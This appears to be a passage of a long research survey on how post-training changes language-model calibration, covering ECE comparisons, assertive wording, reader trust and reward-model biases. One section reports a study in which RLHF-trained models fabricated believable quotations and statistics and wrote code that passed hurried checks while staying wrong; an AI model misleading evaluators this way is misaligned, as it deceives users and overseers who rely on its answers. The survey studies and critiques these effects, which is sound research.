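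According to the paper, ECE and the Brier score here cover all four options, as in OpenAI's diagrams, but some of the published values are too high for that. Gemma 3 4B was right on 57% of the questions after post-training. At that accuracy, no set of probabilities could give a Brier score above 0.36 over all four options, yet the published score is 0.381. The values fit a calculation on chosen answers only. In that case, the average rise in ECE of 0.131 is about the same as GPT-4's, which was 0.067 over all options and so roughly 0.13 for chosen answers. If the paper's description is right, the rise is about twice GPT-4's.

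The test also seems to have used only 285 questions, five for each of the exam's 57 subjects, since 15 of the 18 accuracies are whole multiples of 1/285. Qwen3 30B's accuracy gain with the plain prompt would then be two more correct answers, and Gemma 3 27B's would be four. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of a few hundredths on so few questions, so most of the base models may be better calibrated than the table suggests. The 0.022 increase in ECE for Llama 3.1 70B with the plain prompt could be chance, but the increases for Qwen3 4B and both Gemma models are far too large for that.

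### When the two kinds of confidence move in opposite directions

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* adds stated confidence to the comparison. It used three pairs of models and three sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU, and CommonsenseQA. The option with the highest probability counted as the model's answer. A second prompt included that answer and asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that it was correct. Each cell gives the values before and after post-training.

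| Model and questions | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Easy | 80.6% → 81.6% | 49.6% → 60.4% | 0.353 → 0.228 | 0.069 → 0.113 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 71.8% → 71.7% | 59.8% → 68.7% | 0.408 → 0.298 | 0.044 → 0.213 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 85.2% → 82.5% | 27.4% → 39.0% | 0.591 → 0.470 | 0.016 → 0.127 |
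| Mistral-7B, ARC-Easy | 80.1% → 83.4% | 76.6% → 93.8% | 0.108 → 0.119 | 0.084 → 0.102 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 59.6% → 59.7% | 84.9% → 91.5% | 0.366 → 0.354 | 0.012 → 0.223 |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 57.4% → 69.2% | 47.9% → 92.2% | 0.249 → 0.276 | 0.051 → 0.152 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 82.2% → 82.2% | 49.2% → 90.4% | 0.330 → 0.085 | 0.080 → 0.085 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 64.1% → 68.4% | 48.2% → 91.8% | 0.166 → 0.237 | 0.005 → 0.059 |
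| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 70.8% → 75.9% | 46.8% → 91.1% | 0.240 → 0.159 | 0.077 → 0.115 |

Stated confidence rose after post-training in all nine comparisons. Accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount in four, fell in one and hardly changed in the other four, so the paper's summary that confidence rose without a matching gain in accuracy is fair for about half of the comparisons. Token probabilities became worse calibrated in all nine, while stated confidence became better calibrated in six.

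A model's calibration can improve when its confidence rises and its accuracy stays flat, as happened with Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy. The base model was right 82.2% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 49.2%, so it was underconfident by 33.0 points. After post-training, its average stated confidence was 90.4%, so it was overconfident by 8.2 points.

Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU is less simple, because its stated ECE was far larger than the difference between its mean confidence and accuracy. Some of its bins must have been overconfident and others underconfident. With O for the contribution of the overconfident bins and U for that of the underconfident ones,

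ECE = O + U

mean confidence − accuracy = O − U.

For the base model, overconfidence (O) and underconfidence (U) satisfy O + U = 0.408 and O − U = −0.120, so O is 0.144 and U is 0.264. After post-training, O is 0.134 and U is 0.164, so nearly all the improvement came from reduced underconfidence.

The post-trained Qwen's stated confidence had an improved ECE of 0.298, which is still very poor. A model that answered 71.7% of the questions correctly and stated random numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1 would have an ECE of about 0.30. On the same questions, post-training made Qwen's token probabilities less well calibrated, raising their ECE from 0.044 to 0.213.

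ECE can fall even as overconfidence grows. On MMLU, Mistral-7B's mean stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 25.3 points before post-training and by 31.8 points afterwards, but its ECE fell slightly because its few underconfident bins nearly disappeared.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite for confidence stated as a percentage, which was worse calibrated after post-training in all six of their model pairs. The average ECE was 0.393 for base models, 0.549 for post-trained models with the plain prompt and 0.608 in the chat format. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* asked only about the option the model had chosen, which was right between 57% and 85% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options in turn, so exactly a quarter were right. Raising confidence in every answer brings a model closer to an accuracy of 82% but further from one of 25%. An audit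 of ordinary use should ask about chosen answers, because those are what users see.

### Languages missing from the tuning data

A model's higher confidence after post-training may be justified if the training teaches it new facts. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, examined cases where the training teaches little. They tuned three base models on public instruction data, so supervised fine-tuning was the only difference between the versions. They tested the models on two translated exams, GlobalMMLU in 42 languages and MMLU-ProX in 29, with more than 10,000 questions per language. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, normalised over all the options.

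The tuning data contains no Yoruba. After tuning, accuracy on the Yoruba questions stayed about the same, but confidence rose and calibration worsened, which is the usual complaint about post-training. This happened with both tuning sets for which the paper shows diagrams.

The averages over all languages are more mixed. These are the results for one of the tuning sets, Tulu3Mixture:

| Model and exam | Accuracy | ECE |
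|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, GlobalMMLU | 32.6% → 35.9% | 0.051 → 0.185 |
| Mistral-7B, GlobalMMLU | 35.4% → 39.1% | 0.041 → 0.066 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GlobalMMLU | 43.1% → 44.0% | 0.023 → 0.073 |
| Gemma2-2B, MMLU-ProX | 13.7% → 22.3% | 0.040 → 0.100 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-ProX | 23.8% → 31.2% | 0.150 → 0.129 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-ProX | 19.2% → 29.6% | 0.143 → 0.163 |

Mistral-7B's calibration improved on MMLU-ProX, where its accuracy rose by more than 7 percentage points. Its calibration also improved with the other tuning set. So even plain instruction tuning does not always worsen the calibration of token probabilities. The choice of tuning data also affected calibration. Gemma2-2B's ECE on GlobalMMLU rose to 0.185 with Tulu3Mixture and to 0.317 with OpenHermes, though its accuracy differed by only about a percentage point between the two.

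The Yoruba result suggests that a model can learn to be more confident in general, not only about the material it trains on. The same could happen in a technical field that is rare in the tuning data. This is an extrapolation, since Huang and colleagues did not test fields separately, and a model may carry habits between languages more easily than between fields.

### Olmo 2, stage by stage

Most developers publish only the first and last versions of a model, but the fully open Olmo 2 comes with a version from each stage of post-training. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) plotted reliability diagrams for the Olmo 2 base model and for the versions after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The models answered trivia questions in free text, and confidence was the average probability of the tokens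 in the answer. The base model was the best calibrated of the four.

| Olmo 2 7B after | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.163 | 0.300 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.196 | 0.227 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.212 | 0.205 |

Token probabilities became worse calibrated at every stage while stated confidence became better calibrated, as in most of the comparisons in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*. After SFT, token probability was a much better measure than stated confidence, but by the end of post-training both were about equally poor. How well the common advice to ask a chat model for its confidence as a percentage works therefore depends on how far the model's post-training has gone.

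Average token probability can overstate confidence in free-text answers, because a post-trained model may write fuller sentences, whose predictable words raise the average whether or not the answer is right. But this effect can't explain much of the result. When the base model scored the final version's exact answers, the ECE was 0.027, compared with 0.212 when the final version scored them.

The table shows cumulative effects. DPO started from a model that SFT had already changed, and it might have had a different effect on another starting point. Results from a second family of models suggest that its effect can depend on the starting model. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B (the base model, one trained with SFT, and one trained with SFT and then DPO), using a measure that groups answers by meaning. The DPO version was significantly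 miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. In Olmo 2, the damage to token probabilities already present after SFT was greater than the further damage from DPO and RLVR combined.

### One pair, several answers

Several of these studies test Llama 3.1 8B, always with MMLU questions and token probabilities. They find changes in the same direction but of different sizes.

| Source | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
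|---|---|---|
| *Are You Sure You're Sure?* | 0.005 | 0.059 |
| Tan and colleagues | not reported | 0.107 |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, plain prompt | 0.066 | 0.118 |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, chat format | not applicable | 0.167 |
| Kong and colleagues | 0.009 | 0.261 |

The two large-sample estimates for the base model, 0.005 and 0.009, are almost the same. The third, 0.066, may be higher largely because it is based on few questions. For the post-trained version, the highest estimate is more than four times the lowest. Sampling noise can't explain a range that wide, so the prompt and the method of reading the probabilities must greatly affect the estimates.

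An ECE of 0.059 would be acceptable to most users, but at 0.261 the model's confidence would be too inaccurate to use as a probability. A claim about how much overconfidence post-training added therefore means little without the exact prompt. The base model's calibration seems less sensitive to the prompt, perhaps because a multiple-choice question ending in "Answer:" resembles text in its training data.

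### Technical fields and frontier models

There are almost no paired results for any single technical field. The studies above publish averages over all 57 MMLU subjects, which range from engineering to law and history, and five questions per subject would be far too few to give separate results for each. OpenAI's exam results cover chemistry, physics and medicine, but they include only accuracy.

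The closest substitute is ARC-Easy, which covers school science. After post-training, the ECE of token probabilities rose by 0.044 on ARC-Easy and 0.169 on MMLU for Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.018 and 0.211 for Mistral-7B, and by 0.005 and 0.054 for Llama-3.1-8B. The models got more than 80% of the ARC-Easy questions right, which leaves little room for overconfidence, so the smaller increases there don't show that post-training harms calibration less in science.

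*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* compares the calibration of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on medical licensing-exam questions. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. The comparison shows that calibration can improve greatly from one generation of models to the next, but it doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also have different base models.

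There is just as little evidence on frontier models. Outsiders can't run a paired test on a closed model unless the developer gives them the base version, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers have stopped publishing such results. GPT-4's two diagrams from 2023 are still the only published pair for a model that was at the frontier when it came out. Post-training has changed a lot since then, mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so the diagrams are weak evidence about a model released in 2026.

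### Other explanations

Some of the changes may have less to do with confidence than with how base models respond to instructions. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B stated an average confidence of 27.4% on CommonsenseQA, where it was right 85.2% of the time. Its token probabilities on the same questions had an ECE of only 0.016, so they contained accurate information about its confidence that the stated number didn't reflect. Every reply contained a number only because the output was restricted to one, so the replies don't show that the base model treated the request as a question about its answer. Much of the apparent improvement in stated confidence may therefore come from the model learning to answer the question at all. This objection applies much less to the token-probability results, which don't require the base model to follow an instruction about confidence.

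Models may also have seen the questions in training, since MMLU and ARC have been public for years. OpenAI looked for its exam questions in GPT-4's pre-training data, but did not check the much smaller RLHF data. Memorised questions could make the effect of post-training on calibration look smaller than it is. Suppose that both versions of a model have memorised half of the questions and answer those correctly with full confidence. If the model is overconfident in every bin, a measured rise in ECE from 0.04 to 0.21 would correspond to a rise from 0.08 to 0.42 on the unfamiliar half. Memorisation can't easily explain the rise itself, because a model that has learned the answers during post-training becomes more accurate as well as more confident, and accuracy was flat for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on MMLU and for the Yoruba questions. An auditor with unpublished engineering questions could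 find a larger effect than these studies did.

Finally, most of the pairs are small open models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that, with the plain prompt, ECE increased less than half as much in the larger model of each family as in the smaller one. Tan and colleagues found that the ECE of post-trained Qwen2.5 models on trivia was 0.341 at 7 billion parameters and 0.209 at 72 billion. These results suggest that the problem may shrink as models get larger.

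But larger models also make fewer mistakes, and overconfidence can't exceed the error rate, because confidence can't exceed 1. If the ECE values from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cover chosen answers, as seems likely, they can be compared with each model's error rate:

| Family | Smaller model, ECE / error rate | Larger model, ECE / error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 38% | 37% |
| Qwen3 | 79% | 63% |
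| Gemma 3 | 89% | 87% |

By this measure, the choice of family made a large difference, but size made almost none in two of the three families. The larger models had a lower ECE mostly because they were right more often. On questions hard enough to lower their accuracy, they might be nearly as overconfident as the small ones. This matters in technical fields, where an auditor will often choose questions that even a strong model gets wrong.

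## Assertive wording and the accuracy behind it

The paired studies measure confidence by token probability or stated percentage, which most users never see. A person who asks a chatbot an engineering question judges the model's confidence from the wording of the answer, which can sound certain even when the measured confidence is low.

### One answer in three wordings

In the beam example, the model picks a factor of four, and its token probability for that option is 0.72. It could give the engineer this answer in any of three ways:

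- "I'm not sure, but doubling the span may increase the sag by a factor of four."
- "Doubling the span increases the sag by a factor of four."
- "Doubling the span definitely increases the sag by a factor of four."

All three sentences give the same wrong answer and differ only in assertiveness. An audit based on token probabilities would put them in the same bin.

In practice, rewording an answer seldom changes only how confident it sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had GPT-3.5 explain its correct answer that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When the prompt told it to mention that it was not sure, the model added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of wording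 therefore has to check that the content stayed the same.

### How researchers score assertiveness

The simplest method is to count phrases. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, read models' answers and compiled 105 expressions of uncertainty, which they call weakeners, and 76 expressions of certainty, which they call strengtheners. They wrote search patterns for these phrases and checked samples by hand, revising the patterns until they were right more than 90% of the time. Anyone can inspect such a list, but some phrases fall between the two groups, and readers in the same study disagreed widely about whether to rely on answers that contained them.

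Researchers can also ask people to rate how assertive a response is. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had people rate how "assertive and persuasive" each response was on a scale from 1 to 5, so the ratings cover more than hedging. Answers in simple language also tended to get lower assertiveness ratings.

A model trained on human ratings can score far more text. For *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) collected 800 texts from five sources, including news comments, online debates and scientific writing. Fourteen people rated them, and each rater's scores typically correlated at about 0.7 with the group average. The researchers then trained several models to predict the ratings. A fine-tuned GPT-4o did best at first, with less than half the mean squared error of earlier methods.

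Scoring text from an unfamiliar source was harder. When the researchers trained on four sources and tested on the fifth, GPT-4o's error averaged 1.08. An 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which they added in 2025, had an error of 0.87. If the standardized ratings had a variance of 1, as is usual, giving every text the average score would produce an error of about 1, so neither model did much better than that. None of the five sources consists of answers to engineering or medical questions, so an auditor in those fields would need to check the rater against new human ratings.

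Ghafouri and colleagues also compared the GPT-4o rater with 467 people in the United States, who rated explanations that GPT had written. People saw each explanation in its original form and in two rewrites, one more assertive and one less. Across all versions, the correlation between the rater's scores and people's was 0.59 (the paper also gives it as 0.55). The rater could distinguish more assertive versions from less assertive ones, but its scores agreed less with people's within each version. The correlation was 0.37 for the more assertive rewrites, 0.40 for the originals and 0.05 for the less assertive rewrites, which is too low for the rater to be useful in ranking them.

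A single assertiveness score may also combine different qualities. Tsujimura and Tagade (2025), in *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, trained a small Llama model on 645 of the same texts and examined its internal activity. The most assertive texts formed two clusters, one emotional and one built on evidence and statistics. This result is tentative because only 25 texts counted as highly assertive and the researchers labelled the clusters with ChatGPT's help. Still, it suggests that a rater could score an engineering answer highly for citing figures, even if the answer never expresses certainty.

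Some newer work prompts existing models instead of training one. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has several models rate, from 0 to 100, how confident a sentence sounds, using phrases that people have already rated as reference points, and averages their scores. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore subject knowledge. Otherwise, a model might give "definitely a factor of four" a low score because the claim contradicts the beam formula.

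### Does the wording follow the confidence?

Ghafouri and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true, explain each verdict and report how uncertain it was. They used a separate set of statements to improve the calibration of these reports, then compared the adjusted reports with the assertiveness of the explanations and found a correlation of only 0.3.

In the survey of 467 people, the correlation between assertiveness and the model's confidence was 0.05. This figure is lower partly because the rewrites changed the assertiveness of each explanation while the model's confidence in the verdict stayed the same, which weakens any correlation. Among the original explanations alone, the correlation was 0.14. Ghafouri and colleagues also conclude that the explanations were too assertive when confidence was low. This conclusion is harder to establish, because an assertiveness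 score of 0.6 doesn't mean a probability of 0.6.

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues directly compared wording with accuracy by putting 284 MMLU questions to nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families, using 49 prompts. With the ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers expressed certainty or uncertainty. When the prompt asked the models to do so, about 65% did. Across all the prompts that asked for reasoning or a level of certainty, 20% of answers contained an expression of certainty and 14% an expression of uncertainty.

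Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time and those with a weakener 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. The wording was therefore somewhat informative about accuracy, but a reader who took "I'm certain" to mean a 90% chance of being right would have been overconfident by 37 percentage points.

The same phrase can also mean different things in different fields. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reports that models of various sizes used the same phrase at substantially different levels of internal confidence on different question sets, often in line with how hard the questions were. So an auditor who finds that a model's "probably" means 80% on history questions can't assume it means the same in structural engineering.

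*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites 2025 work by Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models still hedged little because they favoured helpfulness and decisiveness. But the detailed figures above come from models of 2023 and 2024. The wording of models used in late 2026 may match their confidence better or worse.

### What readers make of it

To test how readers respond to wording alone, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about the capitals of little-known countries, along with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". The participants had to rely on the answer or say that they would look it up. They relied on nearly 90% of both the replies with a strengthener and the plain statements, but chose to look up about 90% of the replies with a weakener. Readers would therefore probably trust the second and third sentences about the beam to much the same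 degree, and a model that never says "definitely" can still mislead them by leaving out "I'm not sure".

In a second experiment, new groups of 25 people saw complete answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether the answer was right. When strengtheners always came with right answers and weakeners with wrong ones, people made the correct choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five wrong answers with strengtheners in the first 20 rounds. They scored 76% in those rounds and only 86% in the last 30, although the wording was reliable again by then. A third group saw five right answers with weakeners and recovered fully, from 66% to 98%. A few confident errors therefore lowered people's scores for longer than a few needless hedges did. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones, so the scores probably overstate how well people in general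 would do.

Steyvers and colleagues compared the AUROC of readers' confidence with that of the model's own confidence. Readers saw a question and the model's explanation, without any numbers, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers took the model's confidence from its token probabilities for the multiple-choice questions and from P(True) for the trivia.

| Model and questions | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' confidence |
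|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, MMLU | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but readers received very little of that information. Readers' confidence was also much worse calibrated than the models', mostly because readers trusted the MMLU answers too much. Part of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions, which the researchers picked to cover all levels of model confidence evenly. As a result, GPT-3.5 answered 55% of them correctly and PaLM 2 answered 50%. Readers who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have trusted the answers too much even if they had interpreted the wording perfectly.

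Making explanations longer was enough to raise readers' confidence, but it didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", a difference that could be chance. An assertiveness score that ignores length therefore misses part of what persuades readers.

Each explanation had versions that expressed low, medium and high confidence. When the researchers looked only at ratings where the version a reader happened to see matched the model's confidence, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they were no more accurate when they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, probably because most lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they had reason to doubt. An engineer who can check the formula might benefit more.

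### When an answer is always on offer

A fluent answer can also affect people's willingness to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers deliberately chose questions that this model almost always got wrong.

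The table shows the share of questions participants declined to answer. In the paid condition, they gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI | no | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 1b, recorded AI answers | no | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| 2, with confidence ratings | no | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 2, with confidence ratings | yes | 0.21 | 0.02 |
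| 3, reminder of the payment at each question | no | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 3, reminder of the payment at each question | yes | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 4, advice appears unasked | no | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 4, advice appears unasked | yes | 0.39 | 0.07 |

In the unpaid conditions of experiments 2 to 4, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. Some participants must therefore have accepted the model's wrong answers in place of right ones they already had or could have reached. Payment made people consult the AI less often and follow it less, and their accuracy rose, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

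Experiment 2 also allows a rough audit of the participants. Without AI or payment, they were almost calibrated on average, with a mean confidence of 29.6% and 28% of answers right. With AI, their confidence was 75.9% and they got 10% right. This 66-point overconfidence has the same weakness as a model's calibration error on an exam made of questions that models fail, because it describes cases where the advice is wrong. Following a usually reliable adviser would be sensible, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test how often people decline when the advice is usually right. They also didn't vary the wording of the advice, so the experiments show the effect of a ready answer, and a hedged answer might have less effect.

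### What raters reward

If raters prefer assertive answers, preference tuning could train the model to give them. To study raters, Hosking and colleagues instructed five models to answer in different styles, including cautious and authoritative ones, and collected 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of each answer, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers also checked a subset for errors themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

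| Style | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages fit a sample of only about 50 to 60 answers per style, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. The difference could also be real, since the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims. Either way, the crowdworkers marked only about a tenth as many errors as the researchers did in authoritative answers, compared with more than half as many in cautious ones.

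Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may also sound more assertive, so this doesn't show that assertive wording raised the scores. In an earlier part of the study, factual errors lowered quality scores much less than refusals did, so a rater might prefer a confident mistake to an honest refusal.

Zhou and colleagues looked for the same preference in four public datasets used to train a reward model. Strengtheners such as "definitely" were slightly less common in the preferred texts than in the rejected ones (2.72% against 2.95%). Weakeners, or hedges, were also less common in the preferred texts (4.47% against 5.02%). In direct comparisons, people preferred plain text to text with strengtheners, and preferred both to text with weakeners.

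These differences are small, but the reward model trained on the datasets scored plain openings much higher (4.03 on average) than strengtheners (0.82) or weakeners (−1.86). The test used openings such as "I think it's" without an answer after them, so the gaps may be smaller for complete answers. Even so, training a language model to maximize these scores would tend to remove its hedges, and readers take plain statements as certain.

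### Models trained to please raters

Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the supervised fine-tuned version used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF version used more strengtheners. The Llama 2 chat models differed from their base models in the same way. This is the most direct evidence that post-training makes wording more assertive. But the comparison doesn't control for accuracy, so the more assertive wording may partly reflect more correct answers.

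Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated as equally good. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in base model and training data.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained their own models and measured whether people believed the models' answers. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. For the story questions, they used two reward models, a general one trained on chatbot users' preferences and one trained on judgments of such arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, which stood in for a hurried human check. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged answers from before and after the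 reinforcement learning, with 3 minutes per story question and 10 per program.

| Task | Change in share of answers people accepted | Wrong answers people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, but the models became more convincing in ways that went well beyond wording. On the story questions, the trained model invented more believable quotations and statistics and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests people tried.

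*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code for this experiment. The training program cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the stories at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. Training could therefore mainly teach the model to be persuasive, with little chance for it to learn to be correct.

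Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer Llama model and full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and cut stories, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. They didn't repeat the test with human judges, so it's unknown whether the repaired model's remaining errors were more convincing than before. In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, members of the original team argue that cutting long texts is common practice and that real raters also lack the time to check long documents. That fairly describes some training, but the original experiment shows only what can happen when the reward can't detect correctness. It can't show that ordinary RLHF makes models more convincing without making them more accurate.

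### A test with accuracy held fixed

None of these studies measures assertive wording before and after post-training with accuracy held fixed. Wen and colleagues come closest, since they calculated how often people accepted wrong answers using only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. But they measured whether people believed whole arguments, and assertive wording is only one possible reason for that belief.

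A proper test would start with two versions of one model that accept the same prompt, such as the Olmo 2 versions after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. The researcher would keep only the questions on which both versions gave the same answer, so that their accuracy is identical. Including the base model is harder, because it would copy the tone of any worked examples in its prompt.

People who don't know which version produced a reply would then estimate the probability that it is right, as in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, so that the effect of the wording is measured on the same scale as accuracy. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the argument, the researcher could show other readers only the sentence that gives the answer, with the answer hidden. The researcher would also need to record the replies' length, token probabilities and stated confidence, to check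 whether these changed along with the wording.

Suppose the two versions of the invented engineering model gave the same answers on the 170 questions that both got right or both got wrong, and that readers responded to their replies as follows.

| Measure | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' mean confidence, 110 right answers | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Readers' mean confidence, 60 wrong answers | 0.62 | 0.82 |
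| Readers' mean confidence, all 170 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Readers' overconfidence would have risen from 0.02 to 0.19 with no change in the answers. The gap between their confidence in right answers and in wrong ones would also have shrunk from 0.08 to 0.03, making the replies a worse guide to which answers to check. If readers' confidence had risen only on the 110 right answers, the same training would have made the wording more informative.

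## Which training steps raise confidence, and which correct it

To find out which post-training steps raise confidence, researchers apply one step at a time or examine what each one rewards.

### Preference tuning

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reward models used in preference tuning favour high confidence regardless of answer quality. They took nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. In one test, they compared the reward models' scores for two copies of the same answer, one ending with a random confidence from 7 to 10 and the other with one from 0 to 3. In a harder test, they gave the worse answer the high confidence and the better answer the low confidence.

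They tested an ordinary reward model, ArmoRM, and a model trained with DPO, whose probabilities can also serve as scores.

| Outcome | ArmoRM | DPO model |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer wins, no confidence shown | 92% | 75% |
| High-confidence copy of the better answer wins | 97% | 60% |
| High-confidence copy of the worse answer wins | 87% | 59% |
| Worse answer with high confidence beats better answer with low confidence | 59% | 36% |

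ArmoRM preferred the high-confidence copy of a bad answer 87% of the time, whereas a sound reward model would prefer the low-confidence copy. In most pairs, swapping the confidences of the two answers made ArmoRM pick the worse one. The DPO model had the same bias, but much weaker.

Ordinary preference tuning may not raise stated confidence by directly rewarding high confidence scores. Leng and colleagues note that the data for training reward models rarely include a confidence score, and a model that never writes "Confidence: 9" during training can't earn a reward for it. Any bias toward high scores would then have to work indirectly, for example through raters' preference for assertive wording. Still, stated confidence was higher after preference tuning in both pairs of models they compared. On common-sense questions, the supervised versions gave scores across much of the scale, while the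 preference-tuned versions gave mostly high ones.

Token probabilities need a different explanation, because reward models don't score them. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the overconfidence to "preference collapse". If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, a model that reflected the raters would give A 70% of the two answers' combined probability, but preference tuning tends to push A's share well above that. DPO's formula suggests why. Its penalty for a pair keeps shrinking as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the other, so when a pair appears only once, with one winner, the penalty does not keep A's share at 70%. Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

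In Olmo 2, the open model with a published version for each training stage, most of the damage to token probabilities occurred before DPO began, so preference collapse can't be the whole explanation.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours certainty

In RLVR, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question many times, then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The reward doesn't depend on confidence, but training still changes token probabilities because they determine which answer the model gives.

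Take a large group of questions that all look alike to the model. The right answer is C for 70% of them and B for the rest. If the model answers C with probability p and B otherwise, its average reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,

which is highest at p = 1. The model earns most by always answering C, so training pushes the token probability of C towards 1 even though C is right only 70% of the time. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove a general version of this. Unless the training also rewards variety, an optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response.

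Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions has a different optimum. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which averages

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p).

The penalty is smallest at p = 0.7, the accuracy of answering C. This holds only if the model has not memorised the training questions. If it sees the same questions often enough to learn each answer, the penalty is smallest when it gives every learned answer a probability of 1, and it may then be just as certain about questions it has never seen.

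### Supervised fine-tuning and RLVR compared

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models with both methods. For each task they used 500 training examples and took the probability of the final answer token as confidence. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were as follows, with accuracy first and ECE second:

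| Questions | Start | After SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (used in training) | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 |
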